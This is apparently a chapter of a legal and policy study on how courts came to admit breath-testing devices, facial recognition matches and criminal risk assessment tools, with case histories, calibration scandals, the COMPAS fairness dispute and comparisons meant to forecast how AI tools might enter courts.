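In State v. Chun (2008), New Jersey's supreme court considered the Alcotest, made by the German company Draeger. Experts for both sides had examined the source code and found faults, including one that could produce a wrong final figure when a driver gave a third breath sample. The justices ordered corrections and more frequent calibration, and held that the device was reliable enough for its results to be admitted. They also required prosecutors in each case to show that the machine was in working order and that a certified operator had followed the official procedure.

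The Minnesota dispute began in 2006, when a driver named Dale Underdahl asked for the Intoxilyzer's complete source code. The challenge affected thousands of cases, according to *Intoxilyzers*, published on the website of Lori Swanson, the attorney general whose office defended the device. A trial judge ruled in 2011 that the Intoxilyzer's results were usable, and the state supreme court agreed the next year in *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012), with three justices dissenting. The supreme court's decision sent more than 4,000 cases back to the trial courts, according to MPR News' *Minn. court says Intoxilyzer is reliable* (2012).

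Neither challenge persuaded a supreme court to reject the device. The New Jersey review found errors that ordinary testing had missed, which is some support for allowing access to code. But the faults that later put tens of thousands of results in doubt came from how state employees calibrated the machines and kept records, not from the software.

### Calibration failures on a large scale

New Jersey technicians were supposed to check the temperature of the Alcotest's calibration equipment with a thermometer traceable to national standards. A state police sergeant, Marc Dennis, certified machines without doing this properly. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that results from machines calibrated without such a thermometer were inadmissible. According to a later order from the court (2019), the fault affected 20,667 drink-driving cases, more than 13,000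 of which had ended in a finding of guilt. Dennis's calibrations ran from 2008, the year the court approved the device in *Chun*, to 2016.

Most of those readings may have been close to correct. The calibration sample should be at about 34°C, with a permitted error of 0.2 degrees. Courthouse News reports an expert's estimate that an error of one full degree could change a result by 7%, which is less than 0.006 at the legal limit of 0.08. An error of that size could change the outcome for someone near a limit but not for someone at twice the limit. But without a reliable thermometer, nobody could show how large the error had been. The New Jersey Supreme Court was still dealing with the consequences six years later, in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024).

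Massachusetts had a worse problem because its laboratory concealed evidence. Defence lawyers challenged a newer model of the Alcotest, and in 2017 Judge Robert Brennan found the device reliable but the state's calibration methods inadequate for machines certified before September 2014. The state police Office of Alcohol Testing was later found to have withheld hundreds of records, including records of failed calibrations. In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court excluded results from machines certified between June 2011 and April 2019. Insurance Journal's *Massachusetts High Court Opens 27,000 Drunk Driving Cases to Reconsideration* (2023) reported that the misconduct had denied due process to 27,000 defendants.

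Courts do not automatically overturn those defendants' convictions. They presume that the state committed serious misconduct, but a defendant who pleaded guilty must show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so had they known about it, according to the Boston Bar Association. The Northwestern District Attorney's Office, which had about 3,100 affected prosecutions in two counties, says prosecutors would have to prove guilt at any new trial without the breath result. The process is slow. The defendant in the Massachusetts Appeals Court case *Commonwealth vs. D.H.* (2025) pleaded guilty in March 2017 and did not ask for a new trial until July 2023.

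Minnesota's latest problem came to light in September 2025. During every test, the state's breath-testing machines check their accuracy by measuring gas from a cylinder with a known alcohol concentration. Some officers entered the wrong concentration when they replaced cylinders, so the machines compared their measurements with the wrong number. By 6 November the state had listed 455 potentially affected cases in nine places. Prosecutors in Aitkin County had already dropped one charge, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Faulty breath test may have compromised DWI charges*.

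The Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension announced in *BCA verifies results of DWI tests in question, finds they are accurate* (2025) that it had verified the identified results mathematically. That is plausible, because a wrong entry for the control gas need not change the reading of the driver's breath. But the agency was checking its own programme. Chuck Ramsay, a defence lawyer with a client in Aitkin County, argued in FOX 9's *Minnesota BCA identifies more cases impacted by breathalyzer errors* (2025) that nobody knew how many more bad tests there had been in about 13 years of use. The agency has since stopped local police from changing the control gas cylinders.

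| Dispute | What went wrong | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota source code, 2006–2012 | Drivers could not check the software; the court found the device reliable | More than 4,000 cases delayed |
| New Jersey, *Cassidy* | Calibration without a traceable thermometer | 20,667 cases, over 13,000 findings of guilt |
| Massachusetts, *Hallinan* | Inadequate calibration and withheld records | About 27,000 people |
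| Minnesota gas cylinders, 2025 | Wrong control values entered | 455 cases listed by 6 November 2025 |

These figures count results in doubt, and the number of innocent people convicted is unknown and probably much smaller.

### Efficiency against hidden faults

The main argument for settling validity once is that it saves expert time. The *Dantonio* justices quoted a law professor who asked why experts should have to tell "the same truths over and over" in one court after another. If Minnesota drivers contested one breath test in ten, and an expert spent half a day on each, the state would need 950 days of expert time a year. A single large hearing can also test a device better than hundreds of small ones. In Stanton's laser hearing, the state paid for outside defence experts, and in *Chun* the reviewers were able to read the code. An ordinary driver facing a fine could not afford outside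 experts or a code review.

The objection to this arrangement is that the state's duty to prove in each case that the machine was accurate became a formality. The state usually just produces a certificate, issued by the same agency that maintains the machines. New Jersey admitted results from badly calibrated machines for about eight years before the problem became clear, and Massachusetts did so for about six. During that time, individual defendants had little chance of finding the fault, because the evidence of it was in a state laboratory's files. Central maintenance also meant that one careless sergeant could put 20,667 cases in doubt.

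On this evidence, courts were right to stop rehearing the physics and chemistry, because none of the large failures showed that Doppler radar or infrared breath testing was unsound. But they were wrong to assume that certificates would reveal poor maintenance. Closer access to the machines would help, and Ireland has recently moved in that direction. In March 2025 a judge there found that drivers can apply for a full inspection of the Evidenser, the breath tester used in police stations. The High Court saw no error in that ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Drink-driving defendants’ right to question breathalyser evidence upheld* (2026). *DPP loses challenge to court order allowing convicted drink-driver to examine breathalyser* (McCarthaigh, 2026) reported that dozens of other challenges may depend on it.

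An AI tool that gives a simple answer in large numbers of minor cases could follow the same path and be admitted quickly. A legislature or one leading decision could approve the product, and later courts could ask only for a certificate. The comparison is weaker for software that its maker often updates, because the version in use might not have been tested, and a single bad update could affect every case at once.

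## Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with stored pictures of known people and lists the ones who look most similar. Police in Florida have used it since 2001, but after 25 years no American appeals court appears to have approved a facial recognition match as proof of identity. Appeals courts approved fingerprints, DNA profiling, radar and breath testing within twelve years of their first use in the United States.

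Judges have rarely had to decide how reliable facial recognition software is, because police use its matches to find suspects and prosecutors then prove their cases with other evidence.

### How a search works

A search begins with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features. It compares this template with others made from arrest photographs, driving licence pictures or images copied from the internet, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The faces with the highest scores form a candidate list, usually ranked by score. A human reviewer then decides whether any of them could be the person in the probe image.

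Some face will always be the most similar, so ranking first on the list does not identify anyone. If the database has no picture of the culprit, everyone on the list is the wrong person. According to *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), the biometrics expert Michael King told the New Jersey Supreme Court that these systems find similarities, not matches. King added that police may set a low threshold so that the list is always full, and that a score is not a statistical degree of confidence. A score of 95 out of 100 therefore doesn't mean a 95% chance that the two pictures show the same person. In the Miles case, one search ranked the defendant eighth out of ten, while the top five results of another were all photographs of him.

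Bigger databases contain more lookalikes. If one innocent person in a million resembles the probe image closely enough to reach the threshold, a search of ten million people will produce about ten innocent candidates. Clearview AI, whose software many police forces use, advertises more than 70 billion images, or about eight for every person alive. That figure comes from the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports a murder defendant in Cleveland. The brief also cites research in which reviewers made mistakes about half the time when deciding which faces on a list matched the probe image. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's ranking over one's own judgement.

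Laboratory tests are a poor guide to how accurate facial recognition is on street-camera images. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology found that some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Algorithms have improved since then, but they cannot recover detail that a camera never recorded. Security footage often shows a small, blurred or shaded face at an angle. In the Cleveland case, the suspect was far from the camera and seemed to be looking away. Laboratory tests also leave out much of what happens in a police search, including any editing of the probe image, the choice of database and the reviewer's decision.

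### Twenty-five years as an investigative lead

The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, launched its facial recognition system in 2001 and opened it to police across the state and to federal agencies, according to the ABA Journal. New York City's police department (NYPD) began using the technology in 2011. According to Garvie (2023), more than a quarter of American police departments had access to facial recognition by 2016, and police were searching the Florida system about 8,000 times a month. In 2019 the NYPD's facial recognition unit received 9,850 requests and found 2,510 possible matches, or about one for every four requests, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *New York Police Department*.

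Police departments generally tell their officers not to treat a match as proof. The Michigan State Police print a warning at the top of each report that the result is "an investigative lead only" and does not justify an arrest. The NYPD has similar rules. Clearview goes further and states in its reports that nobody may use the results as admissible evidence in court. A prosecutor who wanted to show a jury a Clearview match would first have to explain why that warning should not keep it out.

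Prosecutors usually don't need to present a facial recognition match as evidence. In *People v. Shah* (2025), a Kings Criminal Court case in Brooklyn about a woman grabbed on a bus, facial recognition software from the Department of Homeland Security produced a man's name. Police then put his licence photograph in an array, and the woman picked him out. At trial, the prosecution could rely on her identification without mentioning the software.

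This is why the Frye and Daubert tests have had so little effect on facial recognition. In the Cleveland case, the defence asked for a Daubert hearing, but the trial judge did not hold one because prosecutors said they would not use the match at trial. Draft Rule 707, on machine output, would not have changed that because it would cover only output offered as evidence.

The witness's identification may also be weaker evidence than it looks. The software picks out people who resemble the culprit, so a witness who chooses the same face may be mistaking a lookalike for the culprit too. A jury that doesn't know about the search cannot take this into account.

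Breath tests and DNA software could not have avoided scrutiny in this way, because their output is the evidence. Nobody can tell by looking at a driver that their blood alcohol level is 0.08, but a witness can name the person in a video, or jurors can compare the video with the defendant. AI tools that search recordings or records for suspects will probably follow facial recognition and stay out of trials for a long time. Courts would have to hold a hearing much sooner on an AI tool whose conclusion no human witness could supply.

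### Rulings on matches as evidence

According to *You Can See My Face, Why Can't I?*, a law review note, the first appeal about disclosing facial recognition results seems to have been *Lynch v. State*, decided in Florida in 2018. Officers had photographed a man selling drugs, and an analyst ran the pictures through the Pinellas system, which returned Willie Allen Lynch and four other people. Criminal Legal News reported that Lynch had one star beside his name and the others had none, but that the analyst did not know how many stars were possible. Lynch's lawyer learned of the search eight days before trial. The jury convicted Lynch, and the judge sentenced him to eight years.

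Lynch argued that prosecutors should have handed over the other four photographs under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), which requires them to disclose evidence favourable to the accused. The appeals court disagreed for three reasons, according to a summary quoted by Rijock (2019): Lynch had not shown that the other people looked like him, his lawyer had chosen not to call the analyst, and the jurors had compared the officers' photographs with Lynch for themselves. The first reason is weak because Lynch could hardly show a resemblance without seeing the pictures.

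In *People v Reyes* (2020), the New York trial judge Mark Dwyer came closer to ruling on reliability. A camera had recorded a burglar stealing packages from a Manhattan mail room, and the software produced one possible match, Luis Reyes. A detective pulled Reyes's police file, studied photographs of his distinctive forearm tattoos, and recognised him in the video. Dwyer wrote that, to his knowledge, no New York criminal trial had admitted a match as evidence of identity. Citing Frye, he added that experts did not agree that matches were reliable enough for that purpose. But he heard no expert testimony on this, and the prosecution was not offering the match as evidence. He let the detective's recognition stand and refused to order disclosure about software that had been only "a simple trigger for investigation".

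A Minnesota judge, Andrew Gordon, did hold a full hearing, which lasted a day in May 2024. During the unrest after George Floyd's murder in May 2020, a man carried a television out of a clinic in Saint Paul. An analyst at the Hennepin County Sheriff's Office put a still of him into a program called FaceVACS, which returned 20 booking photographs. She ruled out several people by eye, decided that Gerald Archambault might be the man, and did not keep the results. In September 2024, Gordon granted the defence's request to exclude both the match and the analyst's testimony. He found that neither the software nor the process around it "reliably and consistently" produced accurate results, so they failed Minnesota's version of the Frye test. The case went on because someone had separately given police Archambault's name.

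Rege, one of the experts at that hearing, instead argues in *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations* that the technology is mature and scientifically well founded. But Rege recommends it as an investigative tool and not as "a smoking gun", which is compatible with Gordon's ruling. Gordon's decision doesn't bind other judges, even in Minnesota, and it concerned one program and one office's procedure. It is still better evidence than *Reyes* of how the technology would fare under Frye, because both sides could argue the point.

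### Disclosure in New Jersey

Defendants have had more success finding out how police used the software. Francisco Arteaga, from Queens, became the main suspect in a 2019 robbery of a New Jersey phone shop after a search matched his mugshot to grainy footage. He said he had never been to New Jersey, and police had little other evidence, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). He asked for thirteen items, including the source code, error rates, edited copies of the probe image, the full candidate list and the analyst's qualifications.

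In *State v. Arteaga*, a trial judge refused to order prosecutors to hand over information about facial recognition that the defence had requested. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2023. Prosecutors had argued that it was speculative whether the information would help Arteaga, but the court rejected this argument, according to the EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case. Arteaga's expert had explained why the defence needed each kind of information.

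The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed that ruling on 24 June 2026. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had an informant who knew a man in footage recorded nearby only as "Fat Daddy". They used facial recognition software to search for a match to the man's Instagram picture and found Tybear Miles. Several people later recognised Miles in footage from before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman. NJSACOP (2025), the state's association of police chiefs, argued that the software had played a minimal role and that the state would not mention it at trial.

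The justices unanimously ordered prosecutors to disclose which tools police had used and how they had used them. The search results might help Miles challenge the witnesses or the investigation, or point to someone else, since one search had ranked seven candidates above him. Fasciale wrote that this basic information would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. Miles's lawyer was unsure that the source code would help, and the court refused for now to order its disclosure because the trial judge had not asked whether Miles had a particular need for it.

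The decision partly closes the gap that lead-only use creates, because defendants in New Jersey can now learn about error rates and other possible matches even if the state never offers the match as evidence. That could eventually give courts the evidence about reliability that they have lacked. The decision will not help defendants who never learn that police ran a search, and there may be many of them. The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software.

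### The Cleveland warrant

In February 2024 a street camera recorded a man shooting Blake Story twice in the back. Six days later, detectives saw someone with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk go to a nearby shop. They sent stills from the shop's camera to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview. The search returned eight photographs, including two of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. The centre called Tolbert a "likely match". A detective then applied for a warrant, telling the judge that police had "received an identification" without mentioning facial recognition. Officers searched Tolbert's flat and found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit; the gunman had worn dark Adidas clothes.

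In January 2025, the trial judge excluded all evidence from the search, comparing the match to an anonymous informant's tip. An Ohio appeals court reversed the ruling that September in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), without approving the use of the match. It sent the case back because the judge had never decided whether the detective had knowingly or recklessly misled the court, or whether the rest of the warrant application justified a search.

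The trial court then excluded the evidence a second time, and prosecutors appealed again. The court reasoned in part that a warrant application is a court filing that requires admissible evidence, and Clearview says its results are not admissible. That reason looks vulnerable, because judges may issue warrants based on hearsay and other evidence that would be inadmissible at trial. The argument that the detective presented a tentative lead as a firm identification is stronger. The second appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026). Whichever side wins, the decision will probably address what police must tell a judge rather than how accurate the software is.

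### Wrongful arrests and the case for the tool

By April 2026 the ACLU knew of at least 14 wrongful arrests in which police had relied on a false match. Most of the people arrested were Black. At least two of the arrests involved Clearview, and one of those two people spent five months in jail over a bank fraud. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams, who was accused of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. He was driving from Connecticut to Brooklyn when the incident happened. He was also eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, according to S.T.O.P. (2025), which campaigns for a ban on the technology. In June 2026 the ACLU filed another suit over a match, against a Florida city and several officers, but its allegations are so far unproven (Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026)).

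Fourteen is a small number compared with the thousands of searches one police force can run in a year. But the true number is almost certainly higher, because the count includes an arrest only if someone discovers both the mistake and the software's role in it.

NYPD's *Facial Recognition* defends the tool by saying that it has identified suspects in robberies, assaults and shootings, and that nobody has ever been arrested solely because of a search. Williams's arrest does not necessarily contradict this, since officers may have had something else, such as a witness who picked out the same lookalike, but that possibility makes the claim less reassuring. An Ohio police user told News 5 Cleveland, in *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, that a match is "not evidence" and only gives officers direction.

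Police are right that an unreliable lead, such as an anonymous tip, can still be valuable if they check it properly. Reyes's tattoos were a good check because the software had not used them to find him. Asking a witness to identify the matched face is a poor check, because the software has already chosen that face for its similarity. Critics such as EPIC (2025), a privacy group, say that accuracy varies widely between police systems, so a good record in one city is little reason to trust a match in another.

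Police departments set some limits themselves, and courts can give them force. The NYPD forbids searches outside its own collection of photographs. In 2025 a fire marshal ran a Clearview search for an NYPD detective anyway, and a Manhattan judge later dismissed the case against the man it identified, Zuhdi Ahmed. Internet Cases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* attributes the dismissal to several failures, including the unauthorised search, improper access to licence records and poor disclosure. A Minnesota Senate bill introduced in February 2025, the *Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2025*, would restrict government use of the technology and require reports on it.

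### Entering a technique that prosecutors rarely offer

On the recording sheet, the row for facial recognition covers only its use as proof that a defendant is the person in a picture.

| Technique | First publication | First use | First admission | First appellate approval | Routine admission | First serious later restriction | Offered by, and route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition match | By 2001 | 2001, Florida | None known by 2026 | None known by 2026 | Not by 2026 | None, as courts had not been admitting it | Police, as a lead; a Minnesota court excluded it in 2024 |

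Facial recognition is a censored case, meaning that it had not yet received appellate approval when observation stopped in 2026. The lag from first use to first appellate approval is therefore at least 25 years, and recording it as exactly 25 years would understate it.

The 25-year figure reflects prosecutors' choices more than judges' caution. The defence first asked the Minnesota court to exclude the match in May 2022, and the court did so about two years and four months later. One contested hearing is too few for a base rate, but that interval is more relevant than the 25-year figure to a forecast about an AI tool that prosecutors intend to put before a jury. For a tool that police will use only to find suspects, *Lynch*, *Reyes* and *Miles* are better guides, and the question to forecast is what the defence will be allowed to see.

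## Risk assessment tools in bail, sentencing and parole

A risk assessment tool estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again, break the conditions of release or miss a court date. Judges consult these tools when they set bail or sentence someone, and parole boards consult them when they decide whom to release. Prosecutors seldom offer facial recognition matches as evidence, but judges regularly see risk scores, mostly in proceedings where the rules of evidence don't apply. Illinois prisons were using a tool by 1934, and state supreme courts were still deciding in 2010 whether judges could consider one at sentencing.

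### How a score becomes a percentage

The developer of a risk assessment tool studies people released in the past to find which facts were associated with reoffending, such as a young age or many previous arrests. The developer assigns points to each fact. An official adds up the points for a new person, and the total determines that person's risk band. The stated risk is the reoffending rate of earlier people in the same band.

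Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, built the first tool that a parole system adopted. He used 21 factors and gave a prisoner one point for each factor on which similar men had done better than average. The table shows part of his results for 1,000 parolees, which Schuessler reproduced in a 1950s history of parole prediction.

| Points | Men in the band | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
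| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

A prisoner with 11 points belonged to a band in which 25 of 110 men had broken parole, so his stated risk was 22.7%. Most of those violations were minor, so the stated risk depended heavily on what counted as failure. The figure for the lowest band comes from only 25 men, so the true rate for such men could plausibly have been anywhere from about 55% to 90%.

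Burgess counted every factor equally, but most later tools give some factors more weight. To estimate the risk of a new arrest, the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool from 2013, gives three points for a pending charge, two for being under 23 and one for a previous misdemeanour conviction. A 21-year-old with all three scores 6 out of a possible 13, which converts to 4 on a scale of 1 to 6.

### From Burgess to the First Step Act

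In 1923, S. B. Warner compared the records of 680 men with their outcomes on parole, according to *American Studies in the Prediction of Recidivism*. Burgess's tool came out of a parole scandal in Illinois. Prisoners killed a deputy warden during a 1926 escape, and police searching the deputy warden's office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* that Burgess joined a commission on parole reform and had to sit in on a colleague's statistics class to prepare.

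Illinois had a practical reason to want a quick score. Harcourt (2003) reports in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* that the state's parole board was responsible for more than seven thousand prisoners and spent two or three minutes with each one it saw. Officials adopted Burgess's method within about six years of his 1928 report, and the prison at Pontiac was still using it unchanged in the 1950s.

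| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | Burgess publishes his parole study | A state commission |
| By 1934 | Illinois prisons use his method | Parole officials |
| 1973 | Federal parole guidelines adopt the Salient Factor Score | The US Board of Parole |
| Late 1990s | Experts begin using actuarial scores in commitment trials for sex offenders | Expert witnesses, subject to judges' rulings |
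| 2002 | Virginia extends its sentencing tool statewide | The legislature and a sentencing commission |
| 2013 | Kentucky starts using the Public Safety Assessment | A private foundation and state court officials |
| 2018 | The First Step Act requires a risk tool for federal prisoners | Congress |

The federal parole board used a grid that combined the parole score with the seriousness of the offence to give a recommended range of months in prison. Virginia's legislature wanted to divert about a quarter of the lowest-risk nonviolent offenders from prison, and the state began testing its tool in a few places in 1997. PATTERN, the First Step Act tool, helps determine which federal prisoners can use credits earned by completing programmes to leave prison early.

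Policy changes have removed more tools than findings of inaccuracy have. Maine abolished parole in 1975, and more than ten jurisdictions had ended parole release by 1996, leaving little use for parole scores there. Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onward. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted bail tools, withdrew its support over concerns about racial inequality, and California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. Stevenson and Cox still described the tools as widespread in bail, sentencing and parole decisions in January 2026. They also trace the early tools to eugenic ideas about "born criminals", but say this history does not automatically condemn present use.

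### Why courts did not have to admit them

Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, argued that the risk assessment tool used at his sentencing would fail the Daubert test. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court said in a footnote that it did not need to decide the point because the rules of evidence did not apply at sentencing. They do not apply to parole decisions either.

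Agencies and legislatures usually chose the tools before anyone could object in court. Indiana's judicial conference told probation departments to start assessing offenders' risk in 1995, fifteen years before the state's supreme court considered the practice. Wisconsin's corrections department chose a program called COMPAS in 2012 to help it manage offenders, and judges then received the scores attached to presentence reports. By 2016, Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Oklahoma all had laws or court rules requiring risk assessment in at least some sentencing decisions. Cunliffe (2020) similarly writes that the tools used in Canadian prisons were developed largely to meet administrators' needs.

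Defendants also had mixed incentives to challenge the tools. A low score can support a request for probation or a suspended sentence, so a ruling against all scores would have hurt some defendants.

### Commitment trials, where the evidence rules did apply

Some states can detain sex offenders in a secure facility after their prison terms end if a court finds them likely to offend again. These cases go to trial under ordinary evidence rules, so lawyers could challenge risk scores as unproven science.

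Illinois sought to commit Stephen Simons, who had three convictions for sexual offences against children (*In re Commitment of Stephen E. Simons*, Illinois Supreme Court, 2004). A prison psychologist, Jacqueline Buck, scored him at 13 on a Minnesota tool, which put him in a group said to have an 88% chance of reoffending within six years. Another tool, designed to predict violence, gave a 55% chance within seven years. Simons asked the trial judge to exclude the scores under the Frye test. The judge let the experts testify, and Simons called no witnesses.

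Illinois's appeals courts had disagreed about such scores. In 2002 one panel found that the instruments were still experimental and lacked published, peer-reviewed validation. In 2003 another compared them to insurance tables and thought the Frye test did not apply. The state supreme court agreed with the second panel's result and called the scores "perfectly admissible". It pointed out that experts in at least 19 other states relied on them, and that courts in eight of those states had found that the tools either passed the Frye test or were not subject to it. In March 2005 it ordered the first panel to vacate its contrary decision, as the Illinois Appellate Court later recorded.

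The tools were widely used. An expert in *In re Detention of Bolton*, another Illinois case, testified that at least some evaluators used them in 14 of the 15 states with such commitment laws. But in judging acceptance, the supreme court counted the professionals who assess sex offenders for a living, as earlier courts had counted fingerprint examiners. It did not examine the 88% figure, which came from a study of only 256 offenders divided among several score bands, so Simons' band could have contained only some of them.

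Appellate courts approved actuarial scores quickly, even though defendants could object. A New Jersey appeals court had done so by 2001, and the main dispute in Illinois ended within about three years of the 2002 refusal.

### Malenchik, Loomis and Ewert

Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. His presentence report listed a score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which put him in the high-risk category. The judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years, with two suspended. An Indiana appeals court had said in 2008 that relying on such scores to set a sentence was an abuse of discretion.

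In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 702 did not apply to risk assessment tools. Citing published research, it found the tools reliable enough for judges to consider. Judges could not treat a score as a reason to lengthen a sentence, but they could use it to help decide how the offender would serve the sentence. They could also disregard the score, and the court upheld one judge's decision to do so in a companion case, according to Case Clips (2010), a digest from the Indiana courts.

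This distinction matters less than it seems, because the Indiana court allowed judges to use a score when deciding whether to suspend all or part of a sentence, and that decision can determine how many years someone spends in prison.

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges and received sentences that included six years of confinement. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, had rated him high risk for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violence. The judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation.

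Loomis argued that he could not check a score whose formula the developer, Northpointe, treated as a trade secret, a claim that makers of forensic software have made too. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the answers to the 21 questions about his record and argue that the score was wrong. It upheld the sentence in July 2016 but barred judges from using scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also could not be the deciding factor in whether an offender could live safely in the community. Presentence reports with a COMPAS score now had to carry these cautions:

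- The developer has kept secret how COMPAS weighs its factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people.
- Some studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

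The warnings give judges reasons to doubt a score but no error rate, so judges cannot tell how far to discount it. The limits are also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the supreme court concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". Another judge could say the same after relying heavily on a score, and an appeals court would have trouble telling the difference.

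Canada's highest court required more of the government. Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, had spent over thirty years in federal prison for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Buck had also used four of them on Simons. The tools' developers had tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. A lower court wanted proof that the tools gave false results for Indigenous prisoners, which Ewert did not have. Even his expert could not say whether any cultural bias was slight or severe.

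The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) held that Ewert did not have to prove that the prison service's risk assessment tools were inaccurate for Indigenous inmates to show that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. The service had known of concerns about the tools since 2000 and had done no research to resolve them. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, partly because he lacked proof of inaccuracy. The ruling did not ban the tools or change any decision already made about him. The Court's *Case in Brief* (2018) explains that he would have to challenge such decisions separately.

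Courts in Wisconsin and Canada each considered a risk assessment tool that nobody had properly validated on the people it was rating. Wisconsin's court responded with a warning, while Canada's found that the prison service had broken the law. The outcomes differed largely because a Canadian statute made the prison service responsible for accuracy.

### The dispute over COMPAS and race

One of Wisconsin's required warnings drew on an investigation by ProPublica, a news organisation, published about seven weeks before the ruling. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) noted that the justices had cited the investigation. ProPublica's reporters had obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which of the people scored were arrested again within two years. The table treats a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, as ProPublica did.

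| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk, and white defendants who were arrested again were more likely than Black ones to have been rated lower risk. Northpointe replied with figures like those in the last row. It argued that the tool was not biased because Black defendants with a medium or high score were about as likely to be arrested again as white defendants with such a score.

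Both sets of figures were correct. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that an imperfect tool cannot be fair in both ways when the groups reoffend at different rates.

Take two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 500 will reoffend, and in group B 400 will. Suppose the tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In group A it flags 300 reoffenders, so it must flag 500 people in all. The other 200 are false alarms, or 40% of the 500 people who will not reoffend. In group B it flags 240 reoffenders and 400 people in all, so it produces 160 false alarms among 600 people, or about 27%. The same relationship holds in general:

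false alarm rate = (share who reoffend ÷ share who do not) × (share of flagged people who do not reoffend ÷ share who do) × share of reoffenders flagged

If two groups reoffend at different rates, and a tool's flags are right equally often for both and it misses the same share of each group's reoffenders, its false alarm rates must differ. A developer could equalise the false alarm rates by using different cut-offs for each group, but then a flagged person's chance of reoffending would depend on their group, or the tool would miss a larger share of one group's reoffenders.

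Mathematics alone cannot show which kind of fairness matters more. A defendant wrongly held in jail has good reason to care about false alarms, while a judge comparing two people with the same score needs it to mean the same thing for both. Another problem is that both sides counted arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups could still overstate how many Black defendants will commit crimes.

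The secrecy around COMPAS may have protected little of value. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that its predictions of reoffending were right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as those of people recruited online with no legal expertise. A formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate.

### Whether judges follow the scores

Judges often depart from the scores. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011, before it adopted the Public Safety Assessment. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges changed how they set bail at first but gradually returned to their old habits. She also found that the number of people released rose only slightly, while missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial increased somewhat.

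In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky because of their age. Many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, so their leniency may have reflected a different goal rather than a mistake. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that giving a judge the Public Safety Assessment had little overall effect on bail decisions.

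The change was much larger in New Jersey, where the pretrial jail population fell sharply after the state introduced the same tool statewide in 2017. But the state almost eliminated cash bail at the same time, so the tool probably caused only part of the drop. These tools seem to change outcomes most when a law also changes what judges do with the results.

### Two routes on the recording sheet

Risk tools need two rows because the same kind of score entered by two routes.

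| Technique | First publication | First use | First admission | First appellate approval | Routine admission | First serious later restriction | Offered by, and route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
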